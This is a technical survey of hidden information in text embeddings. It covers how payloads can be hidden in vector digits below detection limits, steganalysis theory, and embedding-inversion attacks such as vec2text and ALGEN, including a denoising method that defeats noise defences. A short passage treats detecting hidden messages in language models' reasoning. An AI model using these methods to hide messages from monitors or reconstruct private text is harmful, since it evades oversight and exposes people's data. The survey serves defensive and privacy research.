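# Hidden Information in Embeddings and Whether Monitors Can Detect It

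## Embeddings, retrieval and what counts as hidden information

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Search engines and AI assistants use embeddings to find material by meaning, so a question about holiday pay can find a document that mentions only annual leave. Organisations keep these lists, also called vectors, in vector databases, which return the ones nearest to a query. A person cannot tell what a text says by looking at its embedding. *Securing Vector Databases*, a Cisco white paper, prints part of one that begins 0.02785527, −0.0033755908, 0.04646089. OpenAI's embeddings have more than 1,500 numbers.

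A security team can search an email for a customer's name, but it cannot search the email's embedding that way, because the embedding is a list of numbers. Someone may still be able to recover the original text from those numbers, or may have altered them to carry other information. How much a vector can hold, and what a monitor would have to examine to detect hidden information, depend first on how embedding and retrieval systems work.

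### From a document to an answer

The most common setting is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers using documents fetched from a database. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) gives a small financial example that covers the whole process.

Software prepares the company's documents before anyone asks a question. It first splits them into passages, or chunks. Chunks typically contain 100 to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), but each chunk in the example is a single sentence. One gives revenue of $8 million in 2023, another gives $10 million in 2024, and a third gives the headquarters as Zurich. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector separately. The database then stores each vector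 with the chunk's text and any metadata. Wanger (2026) describes this practice in *VectorSmuggle*, a study of data hidden in altered database vectors.

Now a user asks by what percentage revenue rose from 2023 to 2024. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the database returns the *k* chunks whose vectors are nearest to it (here, *k* = 3). Software pastes the text of those chunks into the prompt along with the question, and the language model answers that revenue rose by 25%. The prompt also includes the Zurich sentence, because the search returns three chunks even if the third is irrelevant. The language model receives only the text of the chunks, and the vectors are used only for the search.

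"Nearest" usually means highest cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors **a** and **b** with *n* entries each:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖**a**‖ · ‖**b**‖), where ‖**a**‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Length cancels out, so doubling every number in a vector doesn't change its similarities. Many systems scale all vectors to length 1 beforehand, which makes the denominator 1 and reduces the comparison to multiplying and adding. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) scaled the embeddings of 1.6 million scientific papers this way.

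### Spare room in a vector

Suppose the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) is changed to (0.6004, 0.7997, 0). The dot product of the old and new vectors is 0.36024 + 0.63976 = 1, and their lengths are 1 and 1.000000125, so their cosine similarity is about 0.9999999. Search results stay the same unless two documents are nearly tied, but a receiver who knows to check the fourth decimal place finds a 4 and a 7 where there were zeros.

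Real vectors have far more entries, and each normally takes up 32 bits, enough for about seven significant decimal digits. Search does not need all that precision. In *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, Ponel, Polignano and colleagues (2026) measured how reducing it affects retrieval. One of their four models, mxbai-embed-large-v1, produces 1,024 numbers, or 32,768 bits per vector. When they cut each number to 8 bits, which allow only 256 values, the model's average retrieval score stayed the same to two decimal places. Three quarters of the storage, or 3,072 bytes per vector, therefore made no measurable difference to retrieval. That is enough space for roughly 500 words of plain English.

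Compressing the embeddings to one bit per number cut the retrieval score to 49% of its original value, and even the 8-bit version lost about 4% on classification tasks. Ponel and colleagues tested retrieval on only three small collections because the large ones took too long to run. They expect compression to do more damage on larger collections, where the gap between the right document and the closest wrong one is smaller.

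Unused storage is not a safe hiding place either, because many databases do this kind of rounding themselves. If entries range from −1 to 1, each of the 256 steps is about 0.008 wide, so 0.6 and 0.6004 fall in the same step and the payload in the toy example disappears. Hiding data in such a database requires larger changes, which a monitor has a better chance of noticing.

### Leakage, steganography, watermarking and poisoning

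People use "hidden information" for at least four situations, and a check that works for one can be useless for another.

Leakage occurs when an embedding reveals the text it was computed from. Reconstructing that text, or facts about it, from the embedding is called embedding inversion, and trained models can do it well for short passages. Searching for alterations won't detect leakage, because the embedding is exactly what the model produced, so the risk depends on who can access it.

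Steganography is the practice of hiding data, called the payload, inside an innocent-looking object so that no one notices it is there. In *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, Vlasov (2019) describes a General Electric employee, arraigned in April 2019, who had emailed a picture of a sunset to a personal address. The picture concealed 40 Excel and MATLAB files, and the company's intrusion detection system had let it through. In a vector database, the payload would be hidden in altered digits of the embeddings, and it need not be related to the source text. Security researchers also use a broader term, covert channel, for any way of passing information through something that was not meant to carry it.

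A company that sells embeddings may watermark them by adding a faint mark, so that it can later prove that a rival's product derives from them. The mark has to survive attempts to remove it, but it only needs to show where the vectors came from. Böhme (2010), in *Advanced Statistical Steganalysis*, treats watermarking as closely related to steganography, with both usually grouped under "information hiding".

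Poisoning means planting content to change the language model's answers. In the financial example, an attacker might insert a chunk with a false revenue figure for 2024 so that the database returns it and the model relies on it. The chunk's vector can be an accurate embedding of the false text, and there is no secret recipient.

### The warden and the prisoners

The standard model of steganography comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who published the prisoners' problem in the early 1980s. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages on condition that he can read everything, and he hopes to slip in a forgery of his own. The prisoners expect this, so they insist on authenticating their messages, which lets them hide information in the authentication. Simmons later explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that a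 message with *r* bits of authentication can use *l* of them for a secret message, leaving *r* − *l* bits for authentication and the open text unchanged. The low-order digits of an embedding can hide information in a similar way, because the format requires them and nobody expects to make sense of them.

In steganography, the unaltered object is called the cover and the altered one the stego object. The two parties share a secret key, and analysts normally assume that the warden knows the hiding method but not the key. Böhme counts a system as broken once the warden can tell covers from stego objects better than by guessing, even without reading the message. A warden may also alter objects without detecting anything hidden in them. Wartime American postal censors shifted the hands of watches in the mail and reworded telegrams in case the details carried a hidden message. A database that rounds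 its vectors has the same effect by accident.

Christian Cachin, another cryptographer, gave the warden's task a mathematical form. Let P_C be the probability distribution of clean objects and P_S that of altered ones. Their relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)],

summed over all possible objects *x*. A hiding scheme is perfectly secure if the divergence is zero and ε-secure if it is at most ε. The definition is useful because it limits every detector at once. No processing of the data can increase the divergence, a theorem that Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, uses to bound a warden's error rates. Suppose the divergence is 0.01 bits, and the monitor accepts a false alarm on one clean object in a hundred. Then the bound lets the monitor catch fewer than three altered objects in a hundred, however clever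 the method. That holds for a single object. Over a thousand independent ones the divergences add up to 10 bits, and the bound no longer rules out near-certain detection.

To apply the definition one has to know what clean objects look like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that this defeats it for the written reasoning of language models. To collect benign samples one would already need to know which samples contain hidden messages. They propose looking at what a message does for those who receive it. Their steganographic gap compares a suspected receiver with a trusted "sentinel" of similar ability that lacks the code:

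gap = (receiver's improvement from seeing the message) − (sentinel's improvement from seeing it)

If a message lifts the receiver's accuracy on some task from 50% to 80% and the sentinel's only from 50% to 55%, the gap is 25 percentage points. The gap depends on the task and on how capable the sentinel is, so a small one may just reflect the wrong choice of task. The older definition works better for embeddings because anyone with access to the embedding model can run clean texts through it and see what normal vectors look like, although normal vectors for medical notes will differ from those for payroll records.

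### How much can go unnoticed

Here, an embedding's capacity means the largest payload that the vector can carry and a receiver can read back. The largest payload that escapes notice is smaller. *Hiding data inside images using orthogonal moments* (2019) distinguishes the two as "embedding capacity" and "steganographic capacity", and defines the second as the most one can hide with a negligible chance of detection. According to Böhme, overwriting the last bit of every pixel in an 8-bit greyscale image uses 12.5% of the file, but the best methods known in 2010 could not securely hide more than 1% of the cover's size.

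Under the square-root law of steganography, the safe payload also grows only with the square root of the size of the cover. Ker proves a simple version in which the cover consists of *n* independent random bits, each of them 1 with probability *p*. A payload of size *m* changes that probability to *q* for some of the bits, and the warden looks for the payload by counting the ones.

In a cover of *n* = 10,000 bits with *p* = ½, the number of 1s varies around 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. If the touched bits are 1 three quarters of the time, a payload of *m* = 200 raises the expected count by 50, which could easily be chance. Quadrupling the cover only doubles the standard deviation, to 100, so the payload can only double, to 400, without becoming easier to detect. As *n* grows, some detector becomes arbitrarily accurate if *m*/√*n* grows without bound, and every detector approaches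 guessing if *m*/√*n* shrinks to zero.

The square-root law depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that *q* differs from *p*, meaning that the hider disturbs the statistics of the cover. A hider who knew the exact distribution of covers could match it, and the safe payload would then grow in proportion to *n*. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) think a perfect match is unlikely for anything as complicated as digital media. They extend the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before it, but still require the individual changes to be independent. Ker adds that the secret key must grow at least in proportion to the payload, or detection becomes possible even below the square-root limit. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that when the channel adds no noise,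 good coding lets about √*n* changes carry on the order of √*n* · log *n* bits. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) calls the law's assumptions fairly restrictive and points to other models that allow payloads proportional to *n*.

Tests on images have supported the square-root law. In a student project at Oxford, Vlasov tested a modern hiding method against a modern detector on two sets of roughly 10,000 photographs, cropped to various sizes. The square-root relationship still appeared to hold, though √*n* · log *n* may describe it more precisely. These results may not carry over to embeddings, and for a vector database it is not obvious whether *n* should count the entries in one vector or the vectors in the whole collection. There is a precedent for counting vectors, since the earliest proofs concerned a payload spread over a batch of objects and a warden who pools the evidence from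 all of them. On that reading, a database with four times as many vectors could hide only twice as much information.

### Scoring a detector

A monitor without the key has to look for vectors that seem unusual. An anomaly detector does this with a statistical model fitted to normal vectors. It scores each vector by how much it differs from them, and the operator picks a threshold above which a vector counts as suspicious. The false-positive rate is the share of clean vectors that score above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of altered vectors that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

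AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random altered item as more suspicious than a random clean one. Suppose three clean vectors score 1, 2 and 4, and two altered ones score 3 and 5. The altered vector scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Some older papers rescale AUC so that guessing gets 0, a measure Böhme lists as "reliability". Readers who mistake this measure for AUC can think a good result is poor.

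A detector with a high AUC can still be impractical. Suppose a database holds a million vectors, 100 of them altered, and a detector catches 90% of the altered ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Wanger therefore reports detection rates at false-positive rates of 1% and 5% alongside the AUC, though even 1% is high for a large database.

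### Four questions to put to each case

Steganography and watermarking require write access to the vector, though leakage is possible without it. Wanger distinguishes three kinds of attacker by their access. An insider can feed documents into the system and read its backups. A thief with stolen database credentials can read the raw vectors but cannot access the pipeline that produces them. A user who can only send queries sees neither the raw vectors nor the pipeline, and has to work from which results come back and in what order.

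The same three attackers illustrate why it matters who can read the vector, because an accomplice who sees only search results cannot use a payload hidden in the fourth decimal place.

Inverting an embedding requires a suitable decoding method but no prior agreement with anyone. To read a hidden payload, the receiver needs a key and, with some techniques, also a record of the changes or the original vectors. That material has to reach the receiver somehow, and a monitor may have a better chance of finding it than of finding the payload.

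Detection also depends on what the monitor can see. Böhme points out that a good cover has to be unpredictable to the warden. The digits of π would make a bad cover because the warden can compute them and compare. An embedding is also predictable to a monitor who has the source text and the exact embedding model, since the monitor can run the model again and check that the numbers match, apart from small computational differences. A monitor who has only the vector can compare it only with other vectors and has to rely on statistics.

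## Recovering text from embeddings with a trained model

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that a trained model can recover short texts from their embeddings. Its method, vec2text, exactly reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages from unaltered embeddings. Thirty-two tokens are about 25 English words, enough for a patient's full name and diagnosis. Companies that rent a vector database often keep their documents and send the provider only embeddings because they assume the vectors reveal little, which is false for short texts. Most later research on embedding inversion either builds on vec2text or tests defences against it.

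### What earlier methods recovered

Some attacks recover only the words in a text, not their order. In 2020, Congzheng Song and Ananth Raghunathan built a model that predicts roughly which words a text contains. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) calls this token-level inversion and uses "sentence-level inversion" for attempts to recover the whole text in order.

Haoran Li, Mingshi Xu and Yangqiu Song attempted whole sentences in 2023 with GEIA, short for generative embedding inversion attack. GEIA gives the embedding to a language model such as GPT-2, which then writes the sentence one token at a time. For a text *x* with tokens w₁, …, wᵤ and embedding φ(*x*), training minimises

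L = −Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | φ(*x*), w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives each correct next token a high probability. The model gets a single attempt and never checks whether its sentence would produce the same embedding.

Morris and colleagues ran both methods on 32-token Wikipedia passages, and neither reproduced a single passage exactly. Each recovered about half of the words, with token F1 scores of 51 for the word-level model and 47 for GEIA. Token F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of output tokens that appear in the original with the share of original tokens that appear in the output. GEIA scored 1 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

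One-step methods can do much better on text like their training data. In *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained and tested a GPT-2 decoder on the same dataset, and it reached a token F1 of about 94.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Vec2text adds the check that GEIA lacks. The attacker has a stolen vector **e** and can run the embedding model φ on any text, which for a commercial model takes only an ordinary API account. (Later attacks manage with much less access.) The attacker is looking for the text whose embedding points in the same direction as **e**:

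x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(*x*), **e**)

Trying every text is hopeless, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴³ sequences of 32 tokens. Vec2text narrows the search with two trained language models, an inverter and a corrector:

1. The inverter turns **e** into a first guess, much as GEIA would.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with φ, which gives a vector **ê**.
3. The corrector receives **e**, **ê**, the difference **e** − **ê** and the words of the guess, and writes a revised text.
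4. The attacker embeds the revised text and repeats the correction until the similarity stops improving or the allotted rounds run out.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the process with a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess has the right name and country but describes an artist born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. Its embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the target. The second guess has the right year and profession, with a similarity of 0.99. The third has the right day and town and lacks only a comma. The fourth is identical to the original, with a similarity of 1.00.

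If the embedding of the guess has a similarity of 1 to the target embedding, the attacker can be confident that the guess is right without seeing the original text. Two different texts could share an embedding, but Morris and colleagues found no evidence that such collisions caused errors.

Most of the method's success comes from comparing the embedding of its guess with the target embedding. When Morris and colleagues trained a corrector that did not receive the embedding of its own guess, it got 4.2% of passages exactly right after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for a corrector that received it. The first guess hardly mattered, since vec2text recovered 50.0% of passages in 20 rounds when it started from random tokens, almost as many as when it started from the inverter's guess.

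The 92% figure also depends on the attacker generating several candidate corrections in each round, embedding them all and keeping those closest to the target. With one candidate per round, the exact recovery rate was 40.6%.

These results are for GTR-base, an openly available embedding model with 768 numbers per vector. Morris and colleagues trained the attack on 5 million Wikipedia passages, and their slowest model took about two days on four graphics processors. They also attacked OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, using web passages from the MS MARCO collection. The attack exactly recovered 60.9% of passages at 32 tokens but only 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens, although the longer reconstructions still had most of the right words (a token F1 of 84).

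A partly wrong reconstruction can still do harm. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on the first 32 tokens of hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced patients' names with invented ones. Vec2text reproduced 26% of these excerpts exactly but recovered the full name in 89%, compared with 11% for the inverter alone. Some errors were small enough for a reader to correct, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson".

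### Do the results hold up?

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems* (2024), Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues found that 50.7% of the passages available for the original test also appeared in the training data, so the attack might have been reproducing memorised passages. They removed the duplicates and tested the published model again, and it still recovered 92.2% of passages exactly. They also noticed that Morris and colleagues had left out GTR-base's final layer. A model trained half as much on the correct embeddings recovered 90.1% exactly.

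Zhuang and colleagues then trained three embedding models that differed only in how they form and compare vectors. The three were about equally good at search, but vec2text recovered 43.0% of passages from one, 50.0% from another and 57.9% from the third. The model with the highest recovery rate averages the vectors of all tokens instead of using the vector of one special token. An organisation could therefore make its embeddings easier to invert without noticing any change in its search results.

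*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a second reproduction, which used the published vec2text models. Most tests used 1,000 texts, but those on unfamiliar kinds of text used only 200 per collection. The study reproduced the main result, with 94.0% exact recovery from GTR-base at 32 tokens. It also reproduced the weak result for longer passages, with 8.1% recovery compared with 8.0% in the original.

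Seputis and colleagues did not reproduce the 60.9% figure for OpenAI's model. Morris and colleagues had never released the attack model they trained for 32-token passages, so Seputis and colleagues used the one trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, which recovered 4.8%. They conclude that a trained attack works best near the length it was trained on. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the same attack model did very well on questions from Quora, which average 16 tokens. This may be because those questions are complete, whereas the researchers had cut the other passages off at 32 tokens.

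The type of text also mattered. On the Quora questions the BLEU score was 95.1, almost the same as in the original study by Morris and colleagues. On tweets it was 57.7, compared with 80.7 in the original, and on long biomedical texts it was 8.6, compared with 22.8. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the original study used several versions of the attack model, and they found that some of its scores were based on as few as 90 samples. The figures for unfamiliar text are therefore less reliable than those for GTR-base at 32 tokens.

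Embeddings can record more than meaning, so a password may not be safe in one. Seputis and colleagues sampled 3,000 passwords from a 2015 leak at the web host 000Webhost and tried to recover them from OpenAI embeddings. The attack, which had no special training on passwords, reproduced 36% of the easy ones (such as "mafia4"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The attack on GTR-base recovered none, and the researchers could not determine why.

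### Commercial embedding models in 2026

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to two commercial embedding models newer than the one Morris and colleagues attacked, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They also included GTR-base for comparison. They trained a separate attack for each model on about 8.8 million web passages. Training the one for text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five GPUs.

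They tested each attack on 800 samples from each of five categories: health-related instructions, general instructions, paraphrased instructions, Wikipedia passages, and snippets of Python, JavaScript and SQL code. Every sample was 60 to 80 characters long, so differences in length could not explain much of the result. The health-related and general instructions came from a public collection of prompts that people give to AI systems, and a language model reworded the general instructions to produce the paraphrased ones. The attack made at most five corrections and kept one candidate per round. The table gives the percentage of texts it recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

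| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

Many of the inexact recoveries were close to the original text. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts token by token in context, all the prose categories scored above 87 out of 100. A high score doesn't guarantee that the details are right. In one illustrative pair, a question about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults was recovered as one about its symptoms and treatment. Someone snooping on a patient would have learned the disease, but an exact-match check counts the attempt as a failure.

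Differences between the columns of the table could come from the attack rather than the embedding models, so the table doesn't show that GTR-base is the safest of the three. Vec2text recovered 9.0% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base here and 92% in the original study, mainly because the attack was set up differently. Morris and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia passages of the same length as the test passages and allowed 50 rounds with the wider search. Elaasar and Lopes trained it on web passages of up to 128 tokens and allowed five rounds. They also trained the inverter for text-embedding-3-small for 136,772 steps, against 34,194 for GTR-base and 45,592 for mistral-embed.

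Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once and give no confidence intervals. They also did not measure how much an attacker could guess without the embedding. Health questions often follow a pattern ("What are the symptoms of…"), which may account for part of the 47.4%. These questions were prompts rather than patient records. The ranking also changes with the measure. Mistral-embed has the highest BLEU score for code and the lowest for paraphrased instructions.

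A successful reconstruction proves that the information is in the vector, but the information may still be there when this attack fails to recover it. Each percentage is therefore a minimum, and does not measure how much text a vector could hold in principle.

### Adding noise

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to every entry of a vector before storing it:

φ_noisy(*x*) = φ(*x*) + λ·ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1

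A larger λ means more noise. Morris and colleagues measured how the noise affects both the attack and search, using GTR-base and ten rounds of correction. The retrieval score in the table is nDCG@10, which rates the top ten search results on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Noise level λ | Retrieval score | BLEU of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
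| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Morris and colleagues found that adding noise at a level of 0.01 to the embeddings lowered the BLEU score of the recovered text by 87% and retrieval quality by only 2%. Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern on five collections. But both studies tested attack models trained on embeddings without noise, and Morris and colleagues warned that a model trained on noisy embeddings might do better.

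Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*. Retraining vec2text on noisy vectors was not enough, because it compares the stolen vector with the embedding of each guess, and both are noisy if the attacker has to use the same protected service. At λ = 0.01, noise moves a 768-number vector by about 0.28. The difference between two noisy vectors is off by about 0.39, so as the guess improves, the corrector ends up responding to noise rather than to errors in the guess.

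Wang and colleagues therefore clean both vectors before comparing them. Normally one would train a denoiser *h* by comparing its output with the clean vector **z**, but their attacker only ever sees the noisy vector **y**. A statistical identity, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, gets around this. For a vector with *d* entries and noise of standard deviation σ (the same quantity as λ), the average squared error of the denoiser satisfies

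E‖*h*(**y**) − **z**‖² = E[‖*h*(**y**) − **y**‖² + 2σ² · div *h*(**y**)] − *d*σ²,

where div *h* measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. The clean vector doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the attacker can minimise the error without knowing it. The attacker does need to know σ, and can estimate it by embedding one text ten times and seeing how much the results vary.

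On GTR-base with noise of 0.01, vec2text retrained on noisy vectors reached a BLEU score of 19.2. The new attack reached 48.8, which is 78% of the 62.5 that vec2text achieved on clean vectors. On GTE-base, an embedding model with a different architecture, the corresponding figure was 72%. With the noise doubled to 0.02, the attack still scored 39.7. Noise of 0.01 therefore no longer protects short texts, although it once seemed to do so with little harm to search. Stronger noise might protect them, but Morris and colleagues tested no levels between 0.01 and 0.1, and search no longer worked at 0.1.

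### Compressing the numbers

The 8-bit rounding that many databases already apply also interferes with inversion. Seputis and colleagues rounded GTR-base embeddings from five collections and ran vec2text on them. On a collection of debate arguments, the BLEU score fell from 59.1 to 19.0 while the retrieval score stayed at 0.281. On Quora questions, BLEU fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. Retrieval quality dropped by at most 2% on any collection. Unlike adding noise, rounding to 8 bits doesn't require the operator to choose the right level.

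The drop is larger than the rounding would suggest. In a vector of length 1 with 768 entries, a typical entry is about 0.04. Unless a few entries are far larger than the rest, rounding to 8 bits shifts each by less than 0.001, and random noise of 0.001 lowered the attack's BLEU score by only a tenth. Other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on it. Seputis and colleagues also point out that an attacker could train on rounded vectors or try to undo the rounding. They did not test this, but the history of noise as a defence suggests that such an attack would work at least in part.

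### Training a protective layer

Noise and rounding disturb all the information in a vector alike. Eguard, which Liu and colleagues developed, tries to remove what an attacker needs and leave the rest. A neural network converts each embedding **e** into a protected vector **e′** of the same length. Its training has two goals. One is good performance on chosen tasks such as finding similar questions. The other is to reduce the mutual information between the text *x* and the protected vector,

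I(*x*; **e′**) = H(*x*) − H(*x* | **e′**),

where H(*x*) is the uncertainty about the text and H(*x* | **e′**) is what remains once the vector is known. If the two are equal, the vector reveals nothing. The equations in the paper maximise this quantity while most of the text calls for reducing it, so anyone rebuilding Eguard would first have to settle which version produced the results.

On T5 embeddings of a sentiment analysis dataset, Eguard cut the attacker's token F1 from 93.9 to 4.8, while sentiment accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.8%. Two methods based on differential privacy, which adds random noise with a formal privacy guarantee, also cut the attacker's F1 to below 10, but sentiment accuracy fell to 61% and 55%. Eguard barely affected a search for similar questions, where the score fell from 96.9% to 96.7%.

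Liu and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who had a copy of Eguard and trained the attack on protected vectors. Token F1 stayed at around 6. Another attack tried to convert the protected vectors back into the originals and recovered fewer than 8% of tokens. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for rounding, but all of these attacks used a one-step decoder. Liu and colleagues did not try an attack like vec2text, in which an attacker with a copy of Eguard could embed a guess, protect it in the same way and compare it with the stolen vector. Protection also weakened noticeably when they trained Eguard on one embedding model and used it on another, so each model needs its own version.

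Other trained defences offer narrower protection. *TextCrafter* (2025) learns what noise to add, but assumes that the attacker cannot obtain the network that generates the noise. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) focuses on the sensitive words in a text and tries to keep the embedding useful for everything else.

### Keeping a secret from the attacker

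Zhuang and colleagues propose transforming each user's embeddings in a way known only to that user. They report that this prevents reconstruction and leaves search results unchanged. How well such a defence protects the text depends on the transformation. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes one that multiplies query and document embeddings by a secret scaling factor. If the factor is a single positive number, it changes a vector's length but not its direction, so an attacker can undo it by scaling the vector back to length 1.

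Encryption is much harder to undo. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that inverting encrypted embeddings produced grammatical sentences unrelated to the original text. Inverting random numbers produced equally fluent text, so a plausible sentence is not evidence that an attack has worked. Of the defences here, encryption seems most likely to still work, but only against people without the key. An insider or a compromised server that can read the decrypted vectors can still invert them.

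### Exfiltration without a hidden payload

If an organisation has already embedded a text, someone who wants to smuggle it out may not need to hide it in altered vectors. They can copy the existing embeddings unaltered and reconstruct the text on another computer. Checks for altered vectors can't detect this, so the organisation has to monitor the copying itself by recording who reads raw vectors, how many they read and where the vectors go.

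Morris and colleagues conclude that embeddings need the same protection as the text behind them. That includes deciding how long to keep them. Elaasar and Lopes note that a company that deletes its documents to comply with data minimisation rules but keeps the embeddings may still hold recoverable text.

Vec2text recovers long chunks less accurately than short ones, and retrieval systems typically store chunks several times longer than the passages it reproduces best. For texts of around 125 tokens, Morris and colleagues reported token F1 scores between 51 and 65, and Seputis and colleagues got only 36 to 44 on four of the same collections. Matches on common words such as "the" account for some of these scores. A database of chat messages or single sentences is therefore much more exposed to this attack than one that stores whole pages.

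Inversion also recovers only what the organisation chose to embed, often with mistakes. A thief can still use a misspelt name, but an encryption key with one wrong character is useless. The attack on OpenAI's embeddings recovered 4% of hard passwords. To get such data out reliably, an exfiltrator would still need a hidden payload.

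## Recovering text with little access to the embedding model

Vec2text needs millions of texts paired with their embeddings, and the attacker has to run the embedding model on every new guess. For one of the attacks that Elaasar and Lopes trained, the stored first guesses alone took up about 192 GB. Later methods need much less. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) showed that about a thousand leaked pairs are enough for a rough reconstruction. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses no leaked pairs but queries the model about 2,000 times per text. With vec2vec, introduced in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an attacker needs only a large collection of vectors, even if they come from a model the attacker cannot identify or query.

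These methods also recover less than Vec2text, which often returns a short text word for word. They mostly return the text's subject and some of its words. Papers on these methods therefore tend to report ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. A score of 10 is very little evidence that a method recovered anything, because unrelated English sentences also share words such as "the".

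*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares six inversion methods and concludes that all of them need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of text and vector. One of the six, TEIA (from *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*), uses leaked pairs to train a stand-in for the embedding model and never queries the original. Another, ZSinvert, needs queries but no training. The comparison leaves out vec2vec, which needs neither model access nor leaked pairs. It also lists ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, but ALGEN needs the matching texts too.

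| Method | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Millions of pairs, and queries for each text | Up to 92% of 32-token passages exactly right |
| TEIA | Up to 8,000 pairs | ROUGE-L of 13 and 22 on two datasets |
| ALGEN | Up to 1,000 pairs | ROUGE-L of 38 to 46 on familiar kinds of text, 15 to 22 on another kind |
| ZSinvert | Queries for each text | The gist of the text |
| Zero2Text | About 2,180 queries for each text | ROUGE-L of 17 to 26 |
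| vec2vec | About 50,000 vectors from an unknown model | Topics, some diagnoses, fragments of emails |

The order is approximate, because anyone who can query a model can also use it to make text-embedding pairs. Leaked pairs matter most when the model is private.

### A thousand pairs and a matrix

In ALGEN, the attacker first trains a generator to turn the embeddings of an ordinary public model back into text. Chen and colleagues did this with 150,000 public texts in three hours on one GPU. The attacker then has to convert the stolen embeddings to match the public model's, because every embedding model arranges its numbers differently.

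The leaked pairs make the conversion possible. The attacker puts the leaked vectors into the rows of a matrix **E**ᵥ, embeds the matching texts with the public model to get a second matrix **E**ₐ, and looks for the matrix **W** that brings **E**ᵥ**W** as close as possible to **E**ₐ. This is ordinary least squares, and its solution is

**W** = **E**ᵥ⁺ **E**ₐ,

where **E**ᵥ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of **E**ᵥ. The attacker then multiplies any other stolen vector by **W** and passes the result to the generator.

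With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN reached a ROUGE-L of 41 on embeddings from two OpenAI models. Vec2text scored below 18 with the same amount of data, though on different victim models. ALGEN's generator scored only 54 on embeddings from its own public model, so a better generator would probably improve the attack more than more pairs would. ALGEN recovered names and dates poorly, scoring 28 to 34 for organisations and 11 to 15 for dates on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed and invented items.

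The ROUGE-L of about 10 that Chen and colleagues also report from a single leaked pair is very weak evidence of text recovery, though they call it a partial success. A matrix fitted to one pair maps every vector onto the same line, so the generator receives almost the same input whichever text the attacker is trying to recover. Random vectors scored 7, while 30 pairs scored above 20, which is clearly better than chance.

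Word-matching scores such as ROUGE-L can also miss a successful attack. When Chen and colleagues applied an English generator to French embeddings, it turned a French definition of an organic compound into an English one. The attacker learns what the text was about, but the ROUGE-L score is low because hardly any words match.

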